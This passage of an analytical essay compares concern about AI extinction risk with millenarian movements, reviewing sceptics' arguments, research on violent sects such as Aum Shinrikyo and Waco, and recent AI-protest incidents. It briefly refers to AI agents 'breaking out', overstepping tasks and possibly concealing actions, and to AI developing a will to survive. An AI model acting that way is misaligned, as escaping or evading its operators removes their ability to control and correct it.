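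Richards and colleagues also compared the case for making extinction a global priority to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite penalty outweighs any probability, however small. The comparison is a fair criticism of anyone who argues that even a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction must come before everything else. But most people worried about AI argue from much higher probabilities, and the earlier example of the testing rule didn't depend on an infinite penalty.

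In the Noema essay, Richards and colleagues also inferred what AI researchers believed from what they did. They asked why researchers who really found extinction plausible would not stop all AI research. They suspected that most would reject the idea and so, at some level, did not believe in the danger. The November 2026 survey weakens that inference, since more than half of its respondents favoured slowing or stopping work at the frontier. But Richards and colleagues were writing three years earlier, when AI was much less capable. They called extinction by a rogue AI unlikely rather than impossible, and wanted some research on it to continue.

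Other sceptics doubt that AI would want anything at all. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) argues that stories of AI developing a will to survive reveal more about people than about language models. Natural selection gave animals a fear of death and a desire for dominance, the argument goes, but engineers design AI and need not include either. The usual reply is that instrumental convergence does not require either instinct.

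That answer depends on the system having a fairly stable aim and planning over a long period. Chatbots that answer one question at a time hardly fit that description, but agents that work on a task for hours or days fit it better, and the break-outs involved agents. Experiments are needed to find out whether training tends to produce stable, long-term aims, and both sides should expect to revise their views as the results come in.

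Ball's October essay in Prospect argued instead that the real counter-argument is about framing, not numbers. He thinks the AI industry has set the terms of the debate by exploiting old stories about intelligent machines and cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. If so, the public should trust industry insiders less, but challenging the framing doesn't show which of the four steps is false. His September article weakened the argument more, because in it he reported Mitchell's account of what had gone wrong at OpenAI.

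### What the two sides disagree about

If the religious comparison were an important reason for doubting the danger, informed sceptics would presumably mention it when they explain their views at length. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first released in December 2025, revised in September 2026) offers a way to check this. It analyses the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026, which feature long interviews, many of them with scientists and technologists.

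Koçak and colleagues used language models to find each guest's conclusions about AI and break the argument for each conclusion into premises. Two models did each task separately and a third combined their answers. The models sorted the premises into facts about the present, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions and value judgments, and filled in premises the guest left unstated. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the resulting arguments, found nothing invented and had no reservations about 196.

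The interviews yielded 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The models compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments in pairs, including arguments from guests who had never met. Where two conclusions contradicted each other, the models looked for the *root* disagreements, those that would remain if the others were resolved. The table shows the average make-up of the arguments and of the root disagreements. Definitions account for the small remainder.

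| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgments | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Guests disagreed about present facts much less than one would expect from how much they discussed them. About two thirds of the root disagreements were about what causes what or what will happen. The disagreement between Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is typical. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with defensive systems at least as clever as the attacking ones, much as spam filters keep up with spam. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because the software would have to stay free of errors indefinitely and the first serious failure might leave no chance to fix it. Both regard extinction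 as unacceptable, but they disagree about how suddenly the danger would arrive and whether people could recover from a mistake.

Koçak and colleagues grouped the optimists' arguments into 38 mechanisms. Only one speaker said that talk of AI doom resembles a new religion. Two others traced the fear to a century of stories about robots, and one blamed prominent men's anxiety about losing their status as the cleverest people. These make up four of the roughly 100 arguments in the optimists' catalogue. The optimists argued far more often that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence (ten speakers) or that the real danger is human misuse of AI (eight).

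Even the speaker who mentioned religion gave a reason that can be checked. The speaker complained that people who predict doom make something up when asked how it would happen. If that is true, it is a good objection whether or not anyone mentions religion.

The podcast is not a fair sample of the public debate. Newspaper columnists and politicians, who often use words like "cult" and "hoax", are less likely to appear on it than engineers are, and a host interested in technical questions will get technical answers. The two models that compared the arguments both found a given conflict about 74 percent of the time, and they missed some of the same conflicts. The study also records the reasons people gave, which may not be the reasons that persuaded them. Still, the study does show that sceptics who talk at length about AI risk rarely need the comparison to make their case.

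### Having evidence and weighing it well

The reply therefore works against anyone who offers the comparison instead of an argument about AI. But it doesn't show that people worried about AI weigh the evidence well, because a community can have a respectable argument and still exaggerate how much each new incident supports it.

People who seek out discussions of AI risk have unusually high estimates. At a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of extinction or severe disempowerment, before the discussion began, was between 40 and 60 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* notes that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 5 percent. The Harvard question was worded slightly differently and was asked more than two years later, after much progress in AI, which may explain part of the gap. But the audience had also chosen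 to attend, and worried people are more likely to do so. We can't tell from these figures whether the audience had better information than the researchers or had mostly been listening to one another.

The break-outs are a good test of how carefully people weigh evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such incidents were 90 percent likely if AI is heading for catastrophe and 60 percent likely if it isn't, since careless security and software that goes too far to complete a task would cause some of them either way. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which raises a 10 percent estimate of the chance of catastrophe to about 14 percent. Someone who jumped to 50 percent would be overreacting, and so would someone who remembered the break-ins but forgot that Anthropic had found no concealment. A sceptic who didn't raise their estimate at all would be underreacting.

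When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to the OpenAI incident. Ball thought the interviewer should have asked whether Coxon had anything else. That would have been a fair question, because the operators could have switched the system off at any time. The incident therefore supports the second step of the argument but not the fourth, which Coxon needed to explain.

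## Which features of millenarian movements go with harmful conduct

People can be right about a danger and still behave badly, so the claim that existential-risk concern leads to harmful conduct needs its own evidence. Critics who call a movement a cult often want listeners to think of Jonestown, the settlement in Guyana where more than 900 members of a Californian church died in 1978, or of the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway. The people responsible for both expected a catastrophe, but so did the members of many groups that never killed anyone. Belief in an imminent end is therefore a poor guide to which groups become violent. Better guides are whether the leader's authority is failing, how hard it is for members to leave, and how the group and the authorities treat each other.

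### How rare mass violence is

Most scholars say "new religious movement" rather than "cult". In *Violence and Religion in Perspective*, Bromley and Melton name six benchmark cases of collective violence from the second half of the twentieth century: the Manson Family, Jonestown, the Branch Davidians, the Solar Temple, Aum Shinrikyo and Heaven's Gate. In another chapter of the same book, they count about twenty newer religions implicated in multiple homicide or suicide in the last years of the century.

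For comparison, they put the number of religious groups in the United States alone at over 2,000. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service's *Doomsday Religious Movements* (2002), dated December 1999, cites an estimate of 1,200 active cults worldwide, about 400 of which expected a catastrophe around the year 2000. Twenty violent groups would be 1 percent of 2,000, or just under 2 percent of 1,200. Both totals are uncertain, because there is no register of such groups and no agreement on which groups to count.

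The count of twenty also leaves out most kinds of harm. It includes a group whose members beat children, hide sexual abuse or refuse medical care for the sick only if several people die, and it omits a group whose bomb fails to go off. In *Millennialism and Violence?* (2017), a Religious Studies Project podcast, the sociologist Eileen Barker said that these movements direct nearly all of their violence at their own members and very rarely attack strangers. The figure of 1 or 2 percent is therefore an estimate of how many groups become involved in mass death, and a poor guide to how many are safe to join.

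The figure also comes from small groups. Catherine Wessinger's definition of millenarianism includes the Khmer Rouge, whose rule killed at least 1.5 million Cambodians in under four years, more than a thousand times as many people as died in all six benchmark cases combined. The Khmer Rouge had an army and a state, and communism and war explain much of what they did. But if the definition is that wide, millenarian movements with political power have killed on an enormous scale.

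### A goal worth killing or dying for

In *How the Millennium Comes Violently*, Wessinger (2000) compared seven groups that expected a catastrophe, most of them violent. She started from the idea of an *ultimate concern*, the goal that matters most to a person or group. Most people change their goals when their lives are at stake, but members of the violent groups held on to theirs and were willing to kill or die for them. In an early draft of the book, Wessinger (1998) wrote that the danger is greatest when members feel persecuted and also see themselves failing to reach the goal.

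She describes three patterns:

- *Fragile* groups use violence to save a goal that internal troubles and outside opposition have put in danger.
- *Assaulted* groups come under attack from police or citizens who think they are dangerous.
- *Revolutionary* groups believe they must overthrow a persecuting government by force.

A group can fit several patterns at once. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese movement that drew on Buddhism, had revolutionary plans, but Wessinger thinks its fragility explains its killings. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, predicted a nuclear war around 1999 and said Aum could avert it by opening a centre in every country and training 30,000 enlightened renunciants by 1993. Walliss recounts in *Charisma, Volatility and Violence* that by 1990 Aum had fewer than 2 percent of that number. Asahara ran for parliament in February 1990 and won 1,783 votes in a district where about half a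 million people voted.

After the election Asahara gave up on saving the world and promised to save only Aum's members. The group began secretly making chemical and biological weapons. On 20 March 1995 its members released sarin, a nerve gas, on Tokyo subway trains, killing at least twelve people and injuring thousands. The immediate aim was to prevent a police raid. Wessinger adds that Asahara had claimed infallible prophecy, so the armageddon he had predicted had to happen.

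The Branch Davidians, who lived near Waco, Texas, are her main example of an assaulted group. They were armed, and their leader, David Koresh, taught that the forces of "Babylon" would attack them. On 28 February 1993 federal agents raided their home over suspected weapons offences, and four agents and six Davidians died. The 51-day siege that followed made Koresh's prophecies look correct, so his followers had no reason to lose hope of reaching their goal.

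Two biblical scholars, Phillip Arnold and James Tabor, went on the radio to argue from the Book of Revelation that God did not intend the Davidians to die in the siege at Waco. Koresh then promised to come out once he had written his interpretation of the book's seven seals. He had finished the section on the first when the FBI moved in with tanks and tear gas on 19 April. Seventy-four Davidians died in the fire that followed, 23 of them children.

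Wessinger blames the authorities more than the Davidians. Her account is persuasive on how the violence began but weaker on how it ended. A special counsel concluded in 2000 that Davidians had started the fire and shot some of their own people, and Wessinger herself had acknowledged that Koresh might have ordered the fire to fulfil a prophecy.

Three years after Waco, the FBI surrounded the Montana Freemen, an armed group who hoped to set off a second American revolution. This time agents consulted scholars, including Wessinger, kept the pressure low, and offered terms that let the Freemen continue their fight in the courts. The Freemen came out after 81 days, and nobody had died. Wessinger is judging a policy she helped to shape, and two sieges of very different groups can't prove much. Still, it is hard to explain by doctrine alone why this siege ended more peacefully than Waco, since the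 Freemen's doctrine was more violent.

### When a leader's authority fails

Sociologists call power *charismatic authority* when it rests on followers' belief in a leader's extraordinary gifts. A prophet has to keep proving those gifts, whereas a bishop or a president can fail and still hold office. Walliss thinks crises of charismatic authority played a major part in nearly all of the violent cases. He finds that these crises were commonly caused by a rebuff or a lost reputation, the exposure of a fraud, or illness.

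The Solar Temple, whose members lived mainly in Switzerland, France and Quebec, suffered all three. One leader, Luc Jouret, made his living as a New Age lecturer, but invitations to speak stopped coming after a Canadian court convicted him over an attempt to buy a gun with a silencer. The other, Joseph Di Mambro, staged appearances by spiritual "masters" at the group's ceremonies. In 1990 his son found out that the effects came from hidden lights and home-made props, including a tin sword presented as Excalibur. Members left and demanded their money back. Di Mambro also had cancer, diabetes and a failing liver.

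Members had expected to survive on farms in Canada when an ecological disaster came, but as these troubles mounted, the leaders came to stress escape from the physical world before the disaster arrived. In October 1994, 53 people died in Switzerland and Quebec, some by suicide and some by murder. The victims included the technician who had run the special effects, his wife and their baby.

In Aum's case, the threat of exposure came from a lawyer, Tsutsumi Sakamoto. The group charged a million yen for a vial of Asahara's blood, claiming that tests at Kyoto University had shown it contained unique DNA. Sakamoto discovered that there had been no tests and threatened to sue for fraud. In November 1989 six members broke into his flat and killed him, his wife and their baby. This was three months before the election, so Aum's humiliating defeat can't have been what first led it to kill.

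Heaven's Gate had no scandal of this kind. Its members expected a spaceship to carry them to a higher level of existence, and believed that only their leader, Marshall Applewhite, could guide them there. He became convinced, wrongly, that he was dying of cancer, and he had no successor. One follower wrote that once Applewhite was gone, "there is nothing left here on the face of the Earth for me". In March 1997 he and 38 followers killed themselves in a rented house near San Diego. The group had never forced anyone to stay and had given money to some people who wanted to leave.

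Loss of authority usually has much milder results. Lorne Dawson, a sociologist whose work Walliss builds on, argues that charismatic authority isn't dangerous in itself and that the risk comes from handling its recurrent problems badly. Bromley and Melton summarise these problems as maintaining the leader's image, limiting how closely followers identify with the leader, turning personal authority into ordinary institutions, and finding new successes. Politicians and company founders face similar problems. Walliss agrees that most groups get through such crises without lasting damage.

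### Isolation, enemies and the police

A failing leader is more dangerous to people who can't leave. Wessinger uses the term "exit costs" for what a member would lose by leaving. Someone who has taken a new name, handed over savings, cut off relatives and come to depend on the group for work has very little to go back to. At Jonestown, people who wanted to go home also had to get out of a jungle settlement whose leaders confined and drugged some of those who tried to leave.

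Total commitment also keeps bad news from the leader. Thomas Robbins, a sociologist of religion, noted that charismatic leaders tend to depend on admirers and to lack friends who will tell them they are wrong. He thought the risk was higher in groups that bound members together through irreversible acts and shared dangers. He also worried about groups that stop recruiting, because they lose contact with people who don't share their worldview. Wessinger sees an end to recruiting as a sign of despair, because it means the members have decided that nobody else is worth saving.

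Scholars also often mention a strict division of the world into good and evil. This makes any criticism look like persecution, and it can make enemies seem less than human. All of the groups in Wessinger's book had some version of it, but she also found it among police officers, reporters and campaigners against cults, and it is common in politics and films.

Members' beliefs about what they must do about evil are more informative. In *Religion and Violence*, the sociologist John R. Hall (2001) separates "warring sects", whose members believe they must fight the last battle themselves, from groups that try to convert people before the end and groups that withdraw to a refuge. He wrote shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and counted al-Qaeda as a warring sect. He thought that most utopian religious movements never become committed to violence unless an established power represses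 them, and that even repression usually doesn't make them violent.

Hall is also the best-known defender of the view that outside opponents push groups into violence. In his account, former members, worried relatives and hostile reporters form an alliance, the state joins in, and the group's fear of persecution comes true. Each side does things the other finds threatening, which gives the other a reason to go further. Criminologists call this *deviance amplification*. The Canadian service, whose job is to look for threats, also listed hasty action by the authorities among the causes of violence.

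Walliss accepts this as a description of Waco but not of the other cases. Heaven's Gate was not under siege in 1997. The Movement for the Restoration of the Ten Commandments of God, a Ugandan group, ended in 2000 with some 780 deaths, after several dates for the end of the world had passed. Disappointed followers had asked for their donations back, and those who complained began to disappear. The details remain unclear, but the trouble seems to have come from inside the group.

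Hall's argument is strongest where officials have stopped a leader from restraining followers. Moojan Momen, another speaker in the Religious Studies Project discussion, described the Bábis of nineteenth-century Iran. Many people expected their leader, the Báb, to raise an army, because he claimed to be the Mahdi, the promised deliverer of Islamic tradition. He worked hard to discourage them, until the government locked him in a remote fortress. Momen thinks that cutting him off from his followers was one of the main reasons they later turned to fighting.

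### Groups that stayed peaceful

In March 1998, reporters from several countries gathered in Garland, Texas, because they thought a mass suicide might soon happen there. A former professor named Hon-Ming Chen had moved there with about 150 followers from Taiwan. The group, Chen Tao, taught that nuclear war would break out in 1999 and that God would rescue the faithful in flying saucers. It predicted that God would announce himself on Channel 18 on 25 March and appear in Chen's front garden on 31 March.

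Wessinger listed ten features of Chen Tao that worried her. Among other things, Chen had set an impossible goal and staked his life on it, he taught that most people in East Asia were possessed by devils, and his followers had already fled one country. She found only three that reassured her. The members answered questions openly, their book condemned suicide as the work of devils, and the television prophecy gave Chen a way to back down. He told reporters that if God did not appear on Channel 18, they should treat the prediction for 31 March as nonsense too.

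God did not appear, and there was no tragedy, although anyone who had only counted the warning signs would have expected one. Chen told the crowd that all of them were God and could shake their own hands, then offered to let his followers stone or crucify him, which they declined to do. The local police, who had taken advice from a religion scholar, did little beyond keeping order. About half the group soon went back to Taiwan because of visa problems.

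The Millerites were a far larger group, with tens of thousands of Americans expecting Christ to return on 22 October 1844. Some farmers left their crops in the fields. When nothing happened, newspapers mocked the Millerites and mobs attacked some of their meeting places, but the Millerites didn't respond with organised violence. Most lived in their own homes, among neighbours who didn't share their belief. The movement also didn't depend entirely on William Miller, who had accepted the October date from another preacher only weeks before. Some Millerites went on to found the Seventh-day Adventist Church, from which the Branch Davidians' parent group later split, so the same tradition of prophecy led to very different conduct.

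The Twelve Tribes, a communal Christian group, faced a raid more like the one at Waco. On 22 June 1984 police and social workers who suspected child abuse raided its homes in Island Pond, Vermont, and took away 112 children. Nobody in the group resisted violently, and a judge sent the children home the same day. But the suspicion had some basis, because the group's doctrine called for hitting children. In 2013 German authorities removed about 40 children from two of its communities after a reporter secretly filmed adults hitting children with canes.

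The table compares six groups, all of which expected the end of the present world.

| Group | Failed prophecy or goal | Pressure from the authorities | Mass killing or suicide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Branch Davidians | Not in 1993 | Yes | Yes |
| Heaven's Gate | Yes | Little | Yes |
| Chen Tao | Yes | Little | No |
| Millerites | Yes | Little | No |
| Twelve Tribes | No | Yes | No |

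Failed prophecy and official pressure do not distinguish violent groups from peaceful ones. Some millenarian groups refuse violence on principle. Jehovah's Witnesses, for example, have expected the end for well over a century, and many have gone to prison or died in Nazi camps because they would not fight.

### Could anyone have predicted the violence?

Robbins, who did as much as anyone to identify the risk factors, wrote in *Sources of Volatility in Religious Movements* (2002) that scholars can't use lists of these factors to predict which groups will turn violent. Many peaceful movements have the same features, and some even have the same combinations of them. Wessinger attached a similar warning to her own list and asked police not to use it as an excuse for aggressive action.

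Warning signs of violence are hard to identify partly because most studies start with a group that killed people and look back for causes. These studies show how common a feature is among violent groups, but not whether it is much rarer among peaceful ones, as a useful warning sign must be.

Suppose that 20 of 2,000 groups will become violent, and that a warning sign appears in all 20 and in a fifth of the other 1,980, or 396 groups. The sign is five times as common in the violent groups as in the rest, a likelihood ratio of 5, which is quite good. An official who investigates every group with the sign will look at 416 groups, of which 20, or about 5 percent, will be violent. Requiring more signs helps, provided that each is equally good and independent of the others.

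| Signs required | Violent groups flagged | Peaceful groups flagged | Share of flagged groups that are violent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20 | 396 | 5% |
| Two | 20 | 79 | 20% |
| Three | 20 | 16 | 56% |

Real signs are less helpful because they tend to occur together. A group that moves to the countryside is likely to be isolated, and so to depend on its leader. If half of the peaceful groups with the first sign also had the second, requiring both would raise the figure from 5 percent to only 9 percent. Violent groups also lack some of the signs. If each sign appeared in 80 percent of violent groups, a rule that required three signs would miss about half of those groups.

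The Canadian Security Intelligence Service proposed five early-warning signs: more illegal activity (especially buying weapons), humiliating circumstances, a move to a rural area, increasingly violent rhetoric, and a struggle over leadership. They fit the Solar Temple well, but the service used that case as its example, and they fit other groups less well. Heaven's Gate members died by suicide in a wealthy suburb without having threatened anyone. The Twelve Tribes moved from a city in Tennessee to a small town in Vermont, and Chen Tao was humiliated in front of reporters from around the world, but neither group ended in mass death.

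A sign that is right one time in twenty can still be useful if the response takes little effort and does little harm. It would justify sending someone to talk to the group, as the police did in Garland, but not an armed raid, which would be a mistake in the other nineteen cases and might provoke the violence it was meant to prevent.

### Belief that the end is near

All six benchmark cases involved a belief in some coming catastrophe; even the Manson Family expected a race war. By the Canadian paper's figures, about a third of groups held doomsday beliefs. If those beliefs were unrelated to violence, the chance that all six violent groups would hold them would be about 1 in 700. The calculation is rough, because scholars may have picked these cases partly for their beliefs and the estimate of a third covers only fears about the year 2000. But it suggests a connection, and Robbins thought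 an apocalyptic worldview might be a necessary condition for the most spectacular violence.

He did not think doomsday beliefs were sufficient for violence, and the same figures support that view. Even if all twenty violent groups had been among the 400 with doomsday beliefs, 95 percent of those 400 would have stayed peaceful.

Surveys also suggest that expecting the world to end soon is common. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) describes a survey of 1,409 American adults by the psychologist Matthew Billet and his colleagues, in which nearly one in three believed that the world would end in their lifetime. Billet's team recruited people from a range of religions, so the figure may not hold for the whole country. But even if only one American adult in ten believed this, that would be more than 25 million people, almost none of whom belong to a violent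 sect.

Billet and his colleagues measured five parts of people's beliefs about the end of the world: how soon it will come, whether humans will cause it, whether God or another supernatural power will, how much influence a person has over it, and whether it will be good or bad. Each participant then read about one kind of global risk, such as pandemics, nuclear war or unregulated AI. People who thought the end was close saw the risk as more severe and supported extreme action against it more strongly. Surprisingly, people who thought the end would be good did too. People who expected a divine cause were less supportive of extreme action.

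In this study, "extreme action" meant measures such as spending a huge share of the national budget on the problem or imposing martial law. These are acts of government, and the researchers did not ask whether participants would break the law or hurt anyone. Martial law would seriously threaten liberty, so the finding bears on what believers might vote for, but it is not evidence that they are likely to become violent themselves. The survey also can't show that the beliefs caused the attitudes, although the pattern remained when the researchers allowed for neuroticism, conservatism, fundamentalism and a taste for conspiracy theories.

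Belief in a coming end may calm some people. Billet told the broadcaster DW that people who expect to play a part in the apocalypse, and a utopia afterwards, can tolerate threats that distress others.

### Which features carry the most weight

The best warning of serious violence is probably earlier, smaller-scale violence. In Peoples Temple, the church that built Jonestown, punishments began with humiliating boxing matches in front of the congregation. Later the leader, Jim Jones, tested his followers' loyalty with rehearsals for mass suicide. In Aum, members forced reluctant devotees into very hot or very cold water as a spiritual exercise. One devotee died, apparently by accident, and members then killed a man who wanted to leave, all before Sakamoto's murder. Wessinger calls such acts rituals of violence and thinks each one makes the next easier to accept. Outsiders seldom see them, so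 former members are often the best source, even though some are bitter.

A crisis of authority is the next feature that goes with harmful conduct, but mainly in groups that are hard to leave. Miller's prophecy failed very publicly, and his followers could go home. Nobody held Applewhite's followers by force either, but most had spent many years apart from their families and believed that nobody else could save them. Such barriers to leaving are easier to check than a leader's state of mind. An investigator can ask who holds members' money, whether members see their relatives, and what happened to the last person who disagreed.

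Beliefs matter most when they give members a part in the violence. Believers who wait for God to destroy the world have nothing to attack, but members of what Hall calls a warring sect believe they have a duty to strike particular targets. The Freemen believed they had such a duty and still surrendered. A stockpile of weapons is stronger evidence of danger than a doctrine, but it is also imperfect, because the Davidians bought and sold guns for a living in Texas, where many people own them.

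Belief in an imminent end matters little by itself, but it becomes more dangerous in combination with the other features because believers think they have less to lose by dying. The members of Heaven's Gate thought the Earth was about to be "spaded under", so they believed they were giving up very little by leaving it.

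## Do groups worried about AI show these features?

Researchers and policy staff who worry about AI show few of the features associated with violence in millenarian movements. Protest organisations show some of them, mainly in the quarrel that split Stop AI in 2025. The small group that outsiders call the Zizians shows several, but fear of AI explains little of what prosecutors accuse its members of doing.

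### Researchers and policy staff

Researchers, policy analysts, charity workers and donors make up by far the largest of these groups. It has no single leader whose failure could discredit everyone else, and a researcher can reject Hinton, Amodei or Yudkowsky and carry on working.

Leaving is also fairly easy, because people who understand AI can find other jobs. It is harder for rationalists whose employer, housemates and friends all belong to the same circle. But an AI company, OpenAI, imposed one of the highest exit costs in this field. Until May 2024, it told departing staff that they could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, refused to sign and expected to lose about $1.7 million. OpenAI dropped the policy after reporters exposed it.

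Only governments can provide most of what this community wants, such as safety tests, laws and treaties. People who hope to persuade Congress have a strong reason to obey the law. No known attack has come from an AI safety institute or policy group.

Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, noticed that AI safety advocates are less open to drastic measures than their claims about the urgency of the danger would suggest. A critic could take this as a sign that they don't really believe what they say, but it is reassuring evidence about their conduct.

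### PauseAI and Stop AI

PauseAI began in the Dutch city of Utrecht in May 2023 and now has chapters in many countries. It wants governments to halt the most dangerous AI development. It counts damage to property as violence and doesn't let volunteers trespass or block doors. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Holly Elmore, who runs the separate American organisation, expelled two activists, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, because they wanted to break the law. In 2024 the two founded Stop AI, which blocks the entrances of AI companies and accepts arrest as part of the protest.

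Protests grew during 2026. *Freeze AI Now* (KQED, 2026) reported a nationwide demonstration in October calling for a freeze on rapid AI development and for better regulation from Congress. AI researchers were among the protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading in November (Katsuyama, *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*, 2026). On 2 December, Elliot Callender, 22, reached the tenth day of a hunger strike at the same building, an extreme measure, but one that puts the striker at risk rather than other people.

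The most alarming episode at a protest group began in November 2025 with an argument at Stop AI over the wording of publicity for a demonstration. Its newly elected leader, Matthew Hall, wanted a more hopeful message than Kirchner did. Hall says Kirchner later demanded access to the group's money and punched him when he refused. He also says Kirchner told him, "The nonviolence ship has sailed for me."

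Stop AI expelled Kirchner. When he missed a court hearing and members found his flat empty, they alerted the police and AI companies. In a statement quoted in Wilkins's *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat*, the group said Hall had feared that Kirchner might get a weapon and use it against AI company employees. On 21 November, OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside after callers told police that Kirchner was threatening to go to OpenAI's offices and "murder people".

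No attack followed. Kirchner was still missing when Goldman wrote in April 2026. In July, Raphael Kahan (2026) reported on the Israeli news site Ynet that the disappearance of a leading activist had raised fears that the movement would turn violent.

Fear of AI was central to Kirchner's activism. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* quotes his view that letting OpenAI build superintelligence was "equivalent to allowing the murder" of people he loved. His intentions in November are much less certain, because the evidence comes from colleagues who had just fallen out with him and from callers to the police, and he has not publicly explained what he meant to do.

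The episode resembles the crises of authority that came before violence in some religious groups, since a founder was losing control of the message and the money. But Kirchner had no followers who depended on him. His colleagues reported him, whereas members of Aum Shinrikyo helped hide killings for years.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at Altman's house in San Francisco, which set a gate on fire. According to the authorities, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, arrived at OpenAI's headquarters less than an hour later and threatened to burn it down. They say he had travelled to the city to kill Altman. Fortune (2026) reported that the federal complaint cites his writing on AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction".

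Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and also faces federal charges. On 8 July, a judge scheduled his preliminary hearing for 19 August (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). His lawyer said that he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment. Police have also looked for a possible accomplice, a young woman who phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026), but that call is very weak evidence of a conspiracy.

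If the complaint is accurate, fear of extinction was the motive, or at least determined the choice of target. The psychosis, if a court accepts it, wouldn't rule that out, because psychotic delusions often draw on ideas the person has met elsewhere. But it would make the case a poor guide to how others with the same fear behave.

Moreno-Gama had posted on both groups' public forums. PauseAI said he had posted 34 messages over two years, none of which called explicitly for violence, and that he had no role in the organisation. In December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." The Decoder reported that a moderator warned him that calls for violence would get him banned. Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and posted nothing more after someone told him it would.

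Both organisations condemned the attack. Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, said violence and intimidation had no place in the conversation about AI, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. These condemnations do not settle whether the movement's language contributed to the attack.

The investor Garry Tan, in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, described the attack as the "predictable endpoint" of an ideology and called Moreno-Gama a PauseAI member, which PauseAI denies. The researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has long criticised both protest groups, acknowledged to Goldman that Elmore never advocates violence, but said that apocalyptic talk can radicalise anxious young people who are looking for a purpose. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, replied that people too easily confuse groups that want regulation with groups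 that want to destroy technology.

Weiss-Blatt is probably right that hearing about extinction makes violence more likely in a few vulnerable people. That would be true even if the warning were entirely correct, so a real danger is still worth warning about. But those giving the warning have reason to avoid claiming more certainty than the evidence allows, and to give frightened people something lawful to do. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that this was why nonviolent organising mattered more after the attack.

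### The group called the Zizians

Authorities link six deaths to a loose circle around Jack LaSota, known as Ziz. ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026) describes the group's members as young computer scientists who appear to share radical beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity and AI. LaSota's lawyers say she rejects the name "Zizian" and denies that she and her friends have formed a cult.

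| Event | Who died | State of the case |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on a landlord, California, November 2022 | Emma Borhanian, a member of the group | Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham await trial after several postponements |
| Killings in Pennsylvania, 31 December 2022 | Richard and Rita Zajko | Prosecutors charged their daughter, Michelle, in June 2026; she denies involvement |
| Killing of the same landlord, January 2025 | Curtis Lind | Maximilian Snyder faces a murder charge |
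| Shoot-out in Vermont, January 2025 | David Maland, a border agent, and a member of the group | Teresa Youngblut has pleaded not guilty and could face the death penalty |

Early in 2026, seven people linked to the group were fighting charges in three states, according to WHYY's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*. Prosecutors haven't charged LaSota with any of the killings. She faces a federal charge of possessing a gun as a fugitive, along with state charges in Maryland. *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton 2026) reported in November that she would defend herself in the federal case. The evidence against Michelle Zajko may be largely circumstantial. *One of the Zizian Cult Members Has Now Been Charged* (Barmann 2026) reports that the district attorney conceded there was no "smoking gun".

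The known motives have little to do with AI. Lind was in a dispute with his tenants over unpaid rent, and prosecutors say Snyder killed him to stop him testifying about the first attack. The Pennsylvania prosecutor described a daughter who had become estranged from her parents, and said her mother had sent an apology a few hours before dying. The deaths in Vermont followed a traffic stop.

A suspect's fear of AI is not enough to establish a motive. If 1% of American adults feared extinction from AI, that would be about 2.7 million people. At the national murder rate of about 5 per 100,000 people a year, they would commit more than 130 murders a year for reasons unrelated to AI. Moreno-Gama's alleged writings link his fear to his target, but prosecutors have produced nothing comparable about the Zizians.

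Concern about AI did play an indirect part, because it drew LaSota to the Bay Area, where she mixed with rationalists before turning against their institutions. The rationalist community values following an argument even to a strange conclusion, which can attract people who have few other checks on their reasoning. But rationalist organisations had barred LaSota from events years before the killings of 2025, and members of the community had published warnings about her circle.

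If prosecutors are right, the group fits the pattern from studies of violent sects quite closely. One attack preceded the others. Some members had cut themselves off from their families, and LaSota, Zajko and another associate had been living out of box trucks when police arrested them in Maryland in February 2025. Zajko has since accused the authorities of persecuting innocent people. LaSota's power is harder to judge, because the main descriptions of her as a leader come from police, prosecutors and former acquaintances.

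### Harm inside the communities

Most harm in high-commitment groups falls on their own members, so the absence of attacks on outsiders is only partly reassuring. The evidence about rationalists and effective altruists is mainly testimony.

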